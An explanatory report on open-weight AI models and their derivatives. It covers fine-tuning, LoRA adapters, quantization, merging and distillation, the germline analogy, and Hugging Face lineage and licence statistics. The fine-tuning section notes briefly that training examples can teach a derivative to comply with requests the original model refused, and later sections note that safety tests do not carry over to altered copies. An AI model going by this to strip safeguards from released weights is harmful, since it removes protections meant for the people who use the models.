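# Open-weight AI models and their derivatives: are released weights a germline anyone can alter?

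## What a germline is, and what it means to release a model's weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computer, change the weights and upload the result as a new model. People now do this on a very large scale, and some researchers who study the resulting models describe them in terms of heredity, with parents, siblings and family trees. Biologists have a fairly precise account of which changes in a living thing can reach its descendants, based on the idea of a germline, the line of cells that carries genes from one generation to the next.

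Qwen2-72B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in June 2024, is a good example of how people build new models from a released one. A user called MaziyarPanahi downloaded it, trained it further and uploaded the result as calme-2.1-qwen2-72b. David Noel Ng, an AI strategist in Munich who publishes as dnhkng, then took that version and altered its structure. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes it to the next. Ng duplicated seven layers in the middle of the stack, so that every input went through them twice. No weight changed its value, but the model grew from about 72 billion weights to 78 billion. Ng uploaded it as RYS-XLarge.

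It took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Ng had found the trick at home, using two gaming graphics cards. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, dnhkng (2026) wrote that performance improved on every test in the ranking. That is slightly overstated, since the model's description page lists changes from a loss of about 2% to a gain of nearly 18%. MaziyarPanahi then trained Ng's version further, and this descendant took over first place. Another user uploaded a copy with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory, titled *ExllamaV2 Quantized version of RYS-XLarge by dnhkng*. Nobody in this chain needed anything from Alibaba after the first download.

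### Weights, open weights and hubs

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by tiny amounts to improve those predictions. The developer ends up with a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, the file for Qwen2-72B is about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. The file holds nearly everything the training produced, including the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the file, freely available software and a powerful enough computer has a working copy of the model.

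The released model at the root of a family is its base model, and a model that someone makes by changing, compressing or combining released weights is a derivative. (Engineers also say "base model" for a model that has not yet had any training in following instructions. That is a different sense of the term.)

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, or weights, the public can download. People often call such models "open source", a phrase Hall considers evocative but imprecise in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, because the developers do not usually publish their training data or code. Tse and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation have both drawn up schemes that grade a model's openness by which components its developer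 releases and under what licence.

To make a new version of an open-source program, a programmer edits the human-readable source and rebuilds the program from it. Outsiders cannot rebuild most open-weight models, because they lack the data and the training code. They have to start from the finished weights, so the new version inherits whatever is in those weights, including things nobody wanted or knew about.

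A hub is a public site where people upload and download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which held 1.86 million models when Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied it for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). By 2026 it had passed three million, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026). A derivative on the site can carry a tag that links it to its parent, and outsiders can use these tags to reconstruct the family trees.

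### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A developer keeps control of a closed model because the model stays on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers send it text over the internet. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer.

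No developer could do that with an open-weight model. The downloaded file runs on someone else's hardware without a connection to the developer, and its owner can copy it as often as they like without loss of quality. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it by then, and they re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

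Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Their judgment is somewhat more credible because the framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight models by the European think tank CFG, also treats containment after release as impossible.

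Repairs face the same difficulty as recalls. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives dangerous instructions in response to some odd phrasing. If the model is closed, the developer replaces the weights on its own servers and every user immediately has the repaired version. If it is open, the developer can only publish corrected weights, and Tse and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees users will download them. Derivatives are harder still to repair, because a new release of the base model does not change a derivative made from the old one unless its maker repeats the work. The developer also does not know how many derivatives exist, since it cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

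### History: the Llama leak of 2023

The leak of Meta's LLaMA was an early demonstration of this. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Applicants had to accept a noncommercial licence, and Meta approved them case by case, CyberScoop reported at the time. About a week later somebody posted a link to all the models on the message board 4chan. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. By then the models were also circulating through torrents, in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Derivatives appeared within weeks. In March researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight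 version, or trained it further on new data, and called the result Alpaca. A team from several universities turned the 13-billion-weight version into a chatbot called Vicuna. Both were academic groups of the kind Meta had meant to admit, so their models may owe little to the leak, but the leak gave everyone else the same starting point. Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, that July.

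### Germline, soma and the single-cell bottleneck

In the late nineteenth century, the German biologist August Weismann distinguished the germline from the soma. The germline consists of the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and the soma is the rest of the body, such as skin, liver and muscle. He held that germ cells produce body cells, but that changes to body cells do not pass back to germ cells. Weismann cut the tails off mice for several generations, and each new litter still grew tails.

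A somatic mutation is a change in the DNA of a body cell, such as sunlight damage to a skin cell. When the cell divides, its daughter cells carry the change and may eventually form a tumour, but the person's children do not inherit it.

They are safe from it because the germline is set apart early in development, a process called germline sequestration. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, describes this as a physical separation of cell lineages, after which mutations in body cells cannot reach the next generation. Mammalian germ cells specialise after only a few cell divisions. Other organisms can pass on mutations from body cells for much longer. Sponges and corals keep stem cells that produce both body tissue and reproductive cells. In plants, on the usual view, the germline separates shortly before flowering, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in the seeds.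 Lanfear thinks the evidence for that view is weaker than its popularity suggests. Botanists know fairly well when plant germ cells become visibly specialised, but the lineage could have separated from the rest of the plant long before. The timing of sequestration varies widely among organisms, and one likely benefit of early sequestration is that fewer harmful mutations are passed on.

The single-cell bottleneck is separate from early germline sequestration, though the two are easily confused. Most animals and plants that reproduce sexually begin life as one cell. In humans this is the fertilised egg, and the trillions of cells in an adult all descend from it, so they start out with near-identical genes. The offspring inherits none of the genetic differences that built up among its parents' cells, except those carried by the one egg and the one sperm. A strawberry plant that grows from a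 runner skips this step, because it develops from a clump of cells that may already differ from one another. An oak that grows from an acorn goes through it, whether or not oaks sequester their germline early.

### Where the comparison starts

Biological comparisons are common in research on AI models. Gilestro applies the mathematics of population genetics to successive generations of models, treating a model trained on a single predecessor's output as asexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues measure family resemblance between models on Hugging Face, mostly using the descriptive text attached to each model as its DNA. The germline comparison concerns the weights themselves and who can pass them on.

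The company that makes a closed model keeps the weights and loads identical copies of each version onto its servers. Talking to the model does not change its weights. If the company wants its next model to reflect what customers typed, it has to collect those conversations and train on them. The company alone decides which weights will be the parent of the next version. A copy on a rented server has no descendants, and if something corrupts it, an engineer deletes it and loads another. This looks a good deal like a sequestered germline. There is also something like a bottleneck, because every copy of a version starts from one file. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, but the altered weights normally stay on the company's machines, so the comparison still holds.

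Any copy of an open model can become a parent, because each download contains everything a person needs to start a new line. Makers of derivatives do not have to begin from the original. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (dnhkng) reported repeating the layer trick on a newer Alibaba model in 2026 and published the code. XpressAI's *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF* applies the same method to a still later model, starting from a compressed copy that a third party, Unsloth, had uploaded. This is like a skin cell founding a new animal. The process can continue for as long as people keep making derivatives. In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected, IBM's Granite 3.1 had descendants down to a fifth generation.

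"Any copy" needs some qualification in practice. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the very largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can make derivatives of them. Ng's two graphics cards were enough for a compressed 72-billion-weight model but would not be enough for every model now on the hubs.

The comparison is also imperfect in two ways. Mutations happen by accident, whereas somebody has to make a derivative, usually for a purpose. The original model also survives, as when Ng rearranged a descendant of Qwen2-72B and Alibaba's own file remained unchanged and available. So if released weights are a germline that anyone can alter, "alter" has to mean that anyone can start a branch, because an outsider who changes a downloaded copy can't change the developer's copy.

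Two questions remain. The first is whether comparing released weights to an unprotected germline helps predict what will happen to them, or whether the two are alike only in being easy to copy. The second is what happens to safeguards that rely on limiting variation. Safety testing is one of these, because a company's test of one set of weights holds for every identical copy but not for the altered versions that other people publish. Each altered version would need its own test, and the person who made it may have neither the means nor the wish to run one.

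Keeping every copy the same also has a drawback. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of the world's applications are built on a few base models, a flaw in one model can cause many applications to fail at once. A closed developer that discovers such a flaw can replace all its copies in an afternoon, but in an open model the flaw stays in each copy until the person running that copy addresses it.

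## How derivatives are made from released weights

Besides making the kinds of changes made to Qwen2-72B, people can combine two or more models into one or train a new model on an old one's answers. The hardware needed varies greatly between methods and determines who can use them. For a model with 7 billion weights, retraining every weight takes more than 100 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, while the least demanding kind of training takes about 5.

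### Full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and a set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the maker wants. The model reads an example and gives a probability to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 1.39 when the model gives the correct token a 25% chance and 0.69 when it gives it 50%. Software then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step the other way:

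new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

To fine-tune a released model, the maker of a derivative trains it on new examples. Each training step changes the weights slightly, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, a small number the maker chooses. After many steps, the file has the same size and structure as the original, but nearly every weight is slightly different. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the new weights as the released weights plus a change, and notes that the change contains as many numbers as the model itself. The examples can teach the model almost anything, including compliance with requests that the original refused.

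Memory is the main obstacle to training. Red Hat (2026), a software company that publishes a tool for estimating memory use, counts four numbers for every weight: the weight itself, its gradient, and two running values that AdamW, the usual training algorithm, keeps to set the size of each step. At four bytes each, they take up 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model, before counting each layer's intermediate results. For a version of IBM's Granite with about 2 billion weights, the tool's estimate is about 56 gigabytes in total. Running the same model at two bytes per weight takes only about 5 gigabytes for the weights.

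Four data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H100, would hold the 7-billion-weight job comfortably. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $1.60 per card-hour in November 2026 for the generation that includes the H100, or about $6.40 an hour for four, but that median also covers several cheaper cards. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 alone at $2.80 an hour in March 2026, down from $6.62 in late 2023. Four would cost about $11 an hour at the March 2026 price. Training needs about three multiplications per weight for each token, so a small job of 3 million tokens would occupy one H100 for roughly five minutes at 40% of its peak speed, if the model fitted on it.

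Full fine-tuning takes more memory as models get larger. At 16 bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight model needs 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 of these cards. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 560, so very few hobbyists will fine-tune it in full.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to avoid changing all the weights. They suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model. Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

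Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose one of these, W, has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces W by W + BA, where A has 16 rows and 4096 columns and B has 4096 rows and 16 columns. A squeezes a list of 4096 inputs into 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 back into 4096 corrections, which the model adds to the output of W. The number 16 is the rank, written r, and the maker chooses it. A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has 131,072 new numbers, under 0.8% of the original. (Most software also multiplies BA by a constant, α/r, which means that the maker can change the rank without having to find a new learning rate.)

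B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins. The gradient steps then change only A and B, so the software doesn't need to store gradients and running values for W, which had taken up most of the memory. Hu and colleagues reported that for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions and one copy of the base model would fit in about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

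The saving in arithmetic is smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for a square weight matrix W with N rows. Full fine-tuning takes N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and N² to find the gradient of W. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr for its two small matrices. With N at 4096 and r at 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

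When training ends, the maker can publish A and B alone, as a small file that works only with its base model. The maker can instead compute W + BA once and publish the result, which looks like any other full set of weights and runs at the same speed as the original. Anyone who has BA can subtract it and recover the original to within rounding error.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using adapters of ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium datasets of instructions and reasoning problems, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning. It learned more slowly when a dataset held more information than the adapter could store. Low rank was enough for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each. If each attempt yields one bit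 of information, right or wrong, the total is about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million numbers in which to store them.

Where the adapter was placed also mattered. Hu and colleagues had attached theirs only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different positions in the text. Thinking Machines got clearly better results by including the other large matrices, even when the number of trained weights was about the same. The company sells LoRA training, so it benefits from a favourable finding, but it also reported that LoRA did worse in some conditions, including training with large batches of examples.

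Models fine-tuned by different methods can score the same on a test and still have different weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the matrices produced by the two methods in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* and found that their structure differs considerably. Passing the same test therefore doesn't establish that an adapted model and a fully fine-tuned one will behave alike elsewhere.

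For most purposes, an adapter is now very cheap to train. NVIDIA says it takes 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Training on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, read three times, uses 3 million tokens. At the late-2026 prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, this costs $1.32 for Qwen3-8B, $2.21 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and $96 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Someone who could never assemble 560 cards can therefore still make a derivative of a 2.8-trillion-weight model, if a company that has the cards is willing to sell the service.

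Larger jobs are affordable too. FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* describes a financial adapter that took 14.9 hours to train on four A5000 workstation cards and cost about $15.50. The same page estimates $312 for fine-tuning OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini through the company's service and $2.7 million for BloombergGPT, a financial model Bloomberg trained from scratch.

### Quantization

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit model needs a coarse grid, and software moves each weight to the nearest point on it. *any4* (2025) describes the usual procedure as scaling followed by rounding. For an evenly spaced grid it is

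q = round(w / s), and the restored weight is s × q

where w is the weight, s is the spacing of the grid and q is the small whole number that goes into the file. The error is at most s/2. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. Then s is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes q = 2, which the model reads back as 0.2. The error is 0.034, within the limit of 0.05. Real formats set a separate s for each small group of weights, so one large weight does not coarsen the grid for the rest. Many also place the grid points closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

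A 7-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 at 4 bits. Storing one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights brings the 4-bit total to about 3.9. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B at 16.06 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4.02 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also tends to run faster, because a computer producing one answer at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

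Plain rounding needs no examples or training. More careful methods run a small sample of text through the model to decide which rounding errors matter most. The numbers of layers and weights stay the same, but nobody can recover the discarded digits from the quantized file alone.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded Qwen3-32B's weights to 4 bits without using any sample text, and its average score on six tests fell by only 0.43 percentage points. In the trained model, the new error from each layer tends to point against the error arriving from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. When the researchers removed this cancellation in 32 of the 64 layers, the final error, relative to the size of the signal, nearly tripled. The closeness of the rounded weights to the originals does not fully explain the small loss, because when they rounded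 a version of the network with random weights just as accurately, the error in the last layer's output was 5.5 times as large.

Most of the average loss came from one test, of resolving ambiguous pronouns, where the score fell by 2.4 points. The model's first choice of next token also changed at between 8% and 13% of positions, depending on the text. A quantized copy therefore closely resembles the original, but tests of the original only approximately predict how the copy will perform.

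### Training an adapter on a quantized model

*QLoRA* (2023) combined the two techniques. It keeps the base model fixed at 4 bits and trains a higher-precision adapter on top. The adapter can learn to compensate for some of the rounding. This lets a model with 33 billion weights fit on one 24-gigabyte card during training, and one with 65 billion fit on a 48-gigabyte card. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses this method to turn a general language model into one that predicts what a protein does.

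Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, publishes minimum memory requirements for adapter training:

| Weights in the model | Adapter on a 4-bit base | Adapter on a 16-bit base |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 5 GB | 19 GB |
| 32 billion | 26 GB | 76 GB |
| 70 billion | 41 GB | 164 GB |
| 405 billion | 237 GB | 950 GB |

A gaming card can handle the first of these, but the figures are bare minimums. *FinLoRA* measured 8.26 gigabytes for a 4-bit Llama 3 8B, while Unsloth lists a minimum of 6 gigabytes for that size. Red Hat says its software has to load the unquantized model onto the card before quantizing it, which can cancel much of the memory saving. Starting from a copy that someone else has already quantized avoids that step.

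### Merging

A merge combines the weights of two or more models without any training. The simplest kind is a weighted average. At each position in the file, the software adds, say, 60% of the weight in model A to 40% of the weight in model B. The models must have the same structure so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

The other common approach uses task vectors, which *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, in other words everything that fine-tuning changed. A merge adds several of them to the base:

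merged weights = base + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2)

The maker picks each λ, usually by trying several values and testing the results. A negative λ subtracts a task vector and makes the model worse at that task, which is useful when the task is unwanted, such as producing insults. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also describes analogies, in which adding one task vector to the difference between two others gives a model some ability at a task it wasn't trained on.

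A toy network with two weights shows the arithmetic of merging. It multiplies its input by each weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and adds the two results. With base weights of (3, −1), an input of 2 gives 6 and an input of −2 gives 2. One person fine-tunes the base to (4, −1), which raises the answer for 2 to 8. Another fine-tunes it to (3, −2), which raises the answer for −2 to 4. Their task vectors, the changes from the base weights, are (1, 0) and (0, −1). An equal average of the two models is (3.5, −1.5), which gives 7 and 3, half of each improvement. Adding both task vectors to the base at full strength gives (4, −2), which keeps all of both improvements, with answers of 8 and 4.

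An unrelated model with weights (−1, 3) gives the same answers as the base, 6 and 2, because the order of an addition makes no difference. But the average of (3, −1) and (−1, 3) is (1, 1), which gives 4 and 0. Averaging two models that behave identically has produced one that behaves differently. Adding the first task vector to the unrelated model also goes wrong. It gives (0, 3), which leaves the first answer at 6 but reduces the second to 0.

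*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes a network's weights without changing what the network does. A large network's neurons can be ordered in a huge number of ways, so two models that start training from different random weights will almost certainly arrange them differently. Fine-tuned versions of one base model inherit the same arrangement, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb it. People who merge models by averaging their weights therefore nearly always choose models with a common ancestor. A common ancestor is not strictly necessary, since researchers have had some success in reordering one network's neurons to match another's before averaging.

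The toy also makes combining models look easier than it is, because each of its weights deals with only one sort of input. In a real model, the changes from two rounds of fine-tuning overlap and can interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, studied models that handle images and text, and concluded that task vectors work to the extent that each one affects the model only on inputs from its own task. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) gives a related explanation. When two task vectors are added to a model, each layer's output is roughly the sum of that layer's outputs in two models with one task vector each. Neither account guarantees that a particular pair of models will combine well, which fits the practice of testing several values of λ.

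Merging models takes one short sum per weight. It needs enough memory or disk space to hold the parent models, but no graphics card, and it needs examples only for testing.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the most common version, the teacher answers many prompts and the student is then fine-tuned on those answers. A more informative version uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 25%, the student learns both figures rather than just the word the teacher picked. The loss is the sum, over all tokens, of p × log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and it reaches zero when the two agree. Anyone with open weights can calculate all of these probabilities. The company behind a closed model usually returns only the text, or the probabilities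 of a few top tokens.

In distillation, no weights pass from teacher to student, so the two can differ in size and structure. Stanford's Alpaca, an early derivative of LLaMA, took its starting weights from Meta and its training examples from a closed OpenAI model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model. Each of the six descends from one model through its weights and from another through its training data. This complicates the germline comparison, because a model whose weights are never released can still have descendants trained on the text its developer sells.

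The price of distillation depends on which teacher is used and how much text it generates. At Thinking Machines' prices, generating 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens, would cost $84 with gpt-oss-120b. One round of adapter training on Qwen3-8B would cost another $44, plus a little for processing the prompts. With Kimi-K3.1-Pro as the teacher, generating the answers alone would cost $2,500. Training a student from random weights costs far more than either, so most people who distil a model start with a student that has already been trained.

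### Which derivatives become parents

Another person could modify the result of any of these operations again, but Laufer and colleagues found that adapters and quantized models on Hugging Face are far less likely than fine-tuned models to have derivatives. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 18 direct derivatives, 13 of them quantized and five fine-tuned. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own.

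A practical reason for this is that Red Hat advises people who fine-tune a whole model to do so at full precision and quantize afterwards, and they can normally still download the full-precision parent. Quantized models do sometimes become parents, as did the compressed copy that XpressAI started from. The figure for adapters may be low partly because of labelling, since an adapter merged into the base model looks just like a fine-tuned model.

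*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traced downloads on Hugging Face, found that further training also dominates the longer lines of descent. In the second round of changes, the leading methods were continued pretraining (7% of downloads), adapters and similar methods (5%), and fine-tuning (4%). Merges are rarer, but Horwitz and colleagues found that descendants of merged language models attract about 30% more downloads than descendants of comparable unmerged models, though they caution that merging may not be the cause.

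| Operation | Data needed | Compute | Parents | Descendants of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Usually thousands of examples or more | About 16 bytes of memory per weight; several data-centre cards for 7 billion weights | One | Common |
| Adapter | 100 to 1,000 examples can be enough | About two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning; from 5 GB for 7 billion weights | One, which it needs in order to run | Uncommon, unless its maker folds it into the base |
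| Quantization | None, or a small sample of text | Rounding only, no training | One | Uncommon |
| Merge | None, apart from tests to choose the proportions | One short sum per weight | Two or more | Fairly common among language models |
| Distillation | The teacher's answers, often 100,000 or more | The teacher's writing plus the student's training | One teacher, and usually the student's own base model | Possible, but hub tags often omit the teacher |

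## How many derivatives exist and what their family trees show

Hubs show only the derivatives that people choose to upload. The largest hub, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. The total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and July, or by about 76,000 a month, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) reports that the first million models took more than 1,000 days and the second million took 335, or about 91,000 a month, so growth was a little slower in the first half of 2026.

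In September 2026, programs labelled as AI agents created about one in seven new Hugging Face repositories, which can hold models, datasets or small applications. The figure is from the company's autumn report, as covered in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

In 2025 Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the site named a parent. If that share still holds, a little under a million models now name one. The true number of derivatives is higher because uploaders can leave the parent tag blank, but some untagged models are small ones that people trained from scratch.

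The largest family descends from Alibaba's Qwen models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or over 200,000 if every model with Qwen in its tags is included. Alibaba's models had more derivatives than Google's and Meta's combined. 凤凰网 reported that the Qwen count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which is about 5% of all models on Hugging Face and perhaps 18% of those with a listed parent. The single model with the most direct derivatives in 2025 was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Large American models increasingly descend from foreign ones. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise converted versions of Chinese models.

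The same account reports that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. (In March Hugging Face had put the first figure at about half, so the counting methods probably differed.) The number of derivatives is therefore a poor guide to how many people use them. Even so, models from independent developers account for a growing share of downloads, up from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Hugging Face describes many of these developers as people who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models.

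### The shape of a family

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a family small enough to follow. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data in 2025, it consisted of IBM's base model and 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of the base model's 18 direct derivatives, both fine-tuned models, had derivatives of their own. The remaining 128 descendants (88%) all came through those two, and one had far more offspring than the other. If the maker of that more prolific model introduced a flaw, the flaw could have reached much of the family without being in IBM's base model.

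Long lines of descent are unusual. The data contain 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 cases (21%) the line goes back to a grandparent, and in 10,965 (6%) to a great-grandparent. The deepest lineages reach nearly 40 generations, but most families are broad and shallow. Similarly, Horwitz and colleagues found that 79% of the models they mapped had no derivatives and had siblings that also had none.

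Merges are rare, but they complicate the family trees because a merged model has two or more parents. Horwitz and colleagues mapped about 63,000 models in 28 separate families and found more than 65,000 links between parents and children. If each model had at most one parent, there would be just under 63,000 links, so about 2,000 must lead to second or later parents. Merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among models that handle images. One connected family of language models already contains almost a third of the mapped models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if merging becomes popular enough, nearly all models on the hub could end up in a single family.

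### Measuring family resemblance

Laufer and colleagues wanted to know whether related models resemble each other as related animals do, so they treated the text describing each model as its DNA. They downloaded the metadata for 1.86 million models, a short structured text that lists details such as the licence, task, languages and software. They also downloaded 1.25 million model cards, the longer pages on which uploaders describe their models.

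To compare two models, they turned each text into a list of numbers, with one number for each common term. The number is how often the term appears in the text, divided by the share of all texts that contain it. A tag that nearly everyone uses therefore counts for little, and an unusual one counts for a lot. The similarity of two lists v and w is

similarity = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries and |v| is the length of v as a vector. The result is 1 if both texts use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The researchers repeated the analysis with unweighted term counts and with a count of the edits needed to turn one text into the other, on both metadata and model cards. The general pattern was the same each time.

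The researchers used only fine-tuning links for this comparison, leaving out merges, adapters and quantized models, so that every model had at most one parent. There were still too many pairs to compare them all, so they drew samples. Granite's five fine-tuned children form five parent-child pairs but ten sibling pairs. A parent with 500 children has 124,750 sibling pairs, and the whole hub had 119.8 million.

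Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and more distant relatives were generally less alike. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

### Why the sibling result points to fast, directed change

Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, with a model resembling its parent more than its siblings. Suppose a trait such as the licence changes in 15% of children, each time to a random new value. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time. Two siblings match only if neither has changed, which happens 72% of the time, or if both happen to change to the same value, which is rare.

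Now suppose that 70% of children change and that they all change to the same value. A child matches its parent only 30% of the time. Two siblings match if both changed (49%) or neither did (9%), for a total of 58%. More generally, if a share m of children change, and two changed siblings have a chance s of ending up with the same value, siblings match with probability

(1 − m)² + m²s

This exceeds the parent-child figure of 1 − m only when m is greater than 1/(1 + s). Even if every change goes the same way, so that s is 1, more than half the children have to change. If changed siblings agree only half the time, the threshold rises to two-thirds. So for any one trait, changes have to be both frequent and mostly in the same direction before siblings match each other more often than they match their parent.

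The traits that Laufer and colleagues report on individually do not change that often. Licences differ between parent and child in 15% of cases and tasks in 23%, so the sibling effect must come largely from other parts of the metadata. Languages are a good candidate, because base models tend to list many, while their derivatives list one or a handful, usually including English. Tags that training software fills in automatically may also contribute. Two people who separately fine-tune the same model with the same software for English-speaking users will produce similar descriptions, and neither will look much like the original developer's.

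The biggest families dominate the sample because the number of sibling pairs grows with the square of the number of children. A single parent with 10,000 fine-tuned children would supply about 50 million of the 119.8 million pairs. The result therefore mostly describes very popular models and may not hold for a family like Granite's. Even within the data, it did not hold for one of the four-model arrangements that the researchers sampled, in which a parent and child were more alike than a pair of siblings.

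### Licences loosen and documentation shrinks

Licence changes between parent and child models tend to run in a consistent direction. In about 48,000 of 320,065 parent-child links (14.98%), the child's licence differed from the parent's. Laufer and colleagues looked for an order of the 20 most common licences in which as many of these changes as possible ran from a licence earlier in the order to one later in it. The order they found captured 84% of the changes. If changes had no overall direction, the best order would capture only a little more than half.

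Google's Gemma licence and the licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 are at the top of the order, and all of them restrict what users may do. Most of the licences near the bottom allow commercial use and modification, some on condition that derivatives stay equally open. The order generally runs from restrictive to permissive, with a few exceptions, such as a non-commercial licence in fourteenth place. The most striking case is Gemma, whose licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement and forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives that have a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms.

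Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. That may be right, but carelessness would produce the same data. Someone who picks Apache 2.0 from a menu out of habit may never have read the Gemma licence. Either way, anyone who downloads the derivative sees terms that the original developer may not have agreed to, whether or not a court would uphold them.

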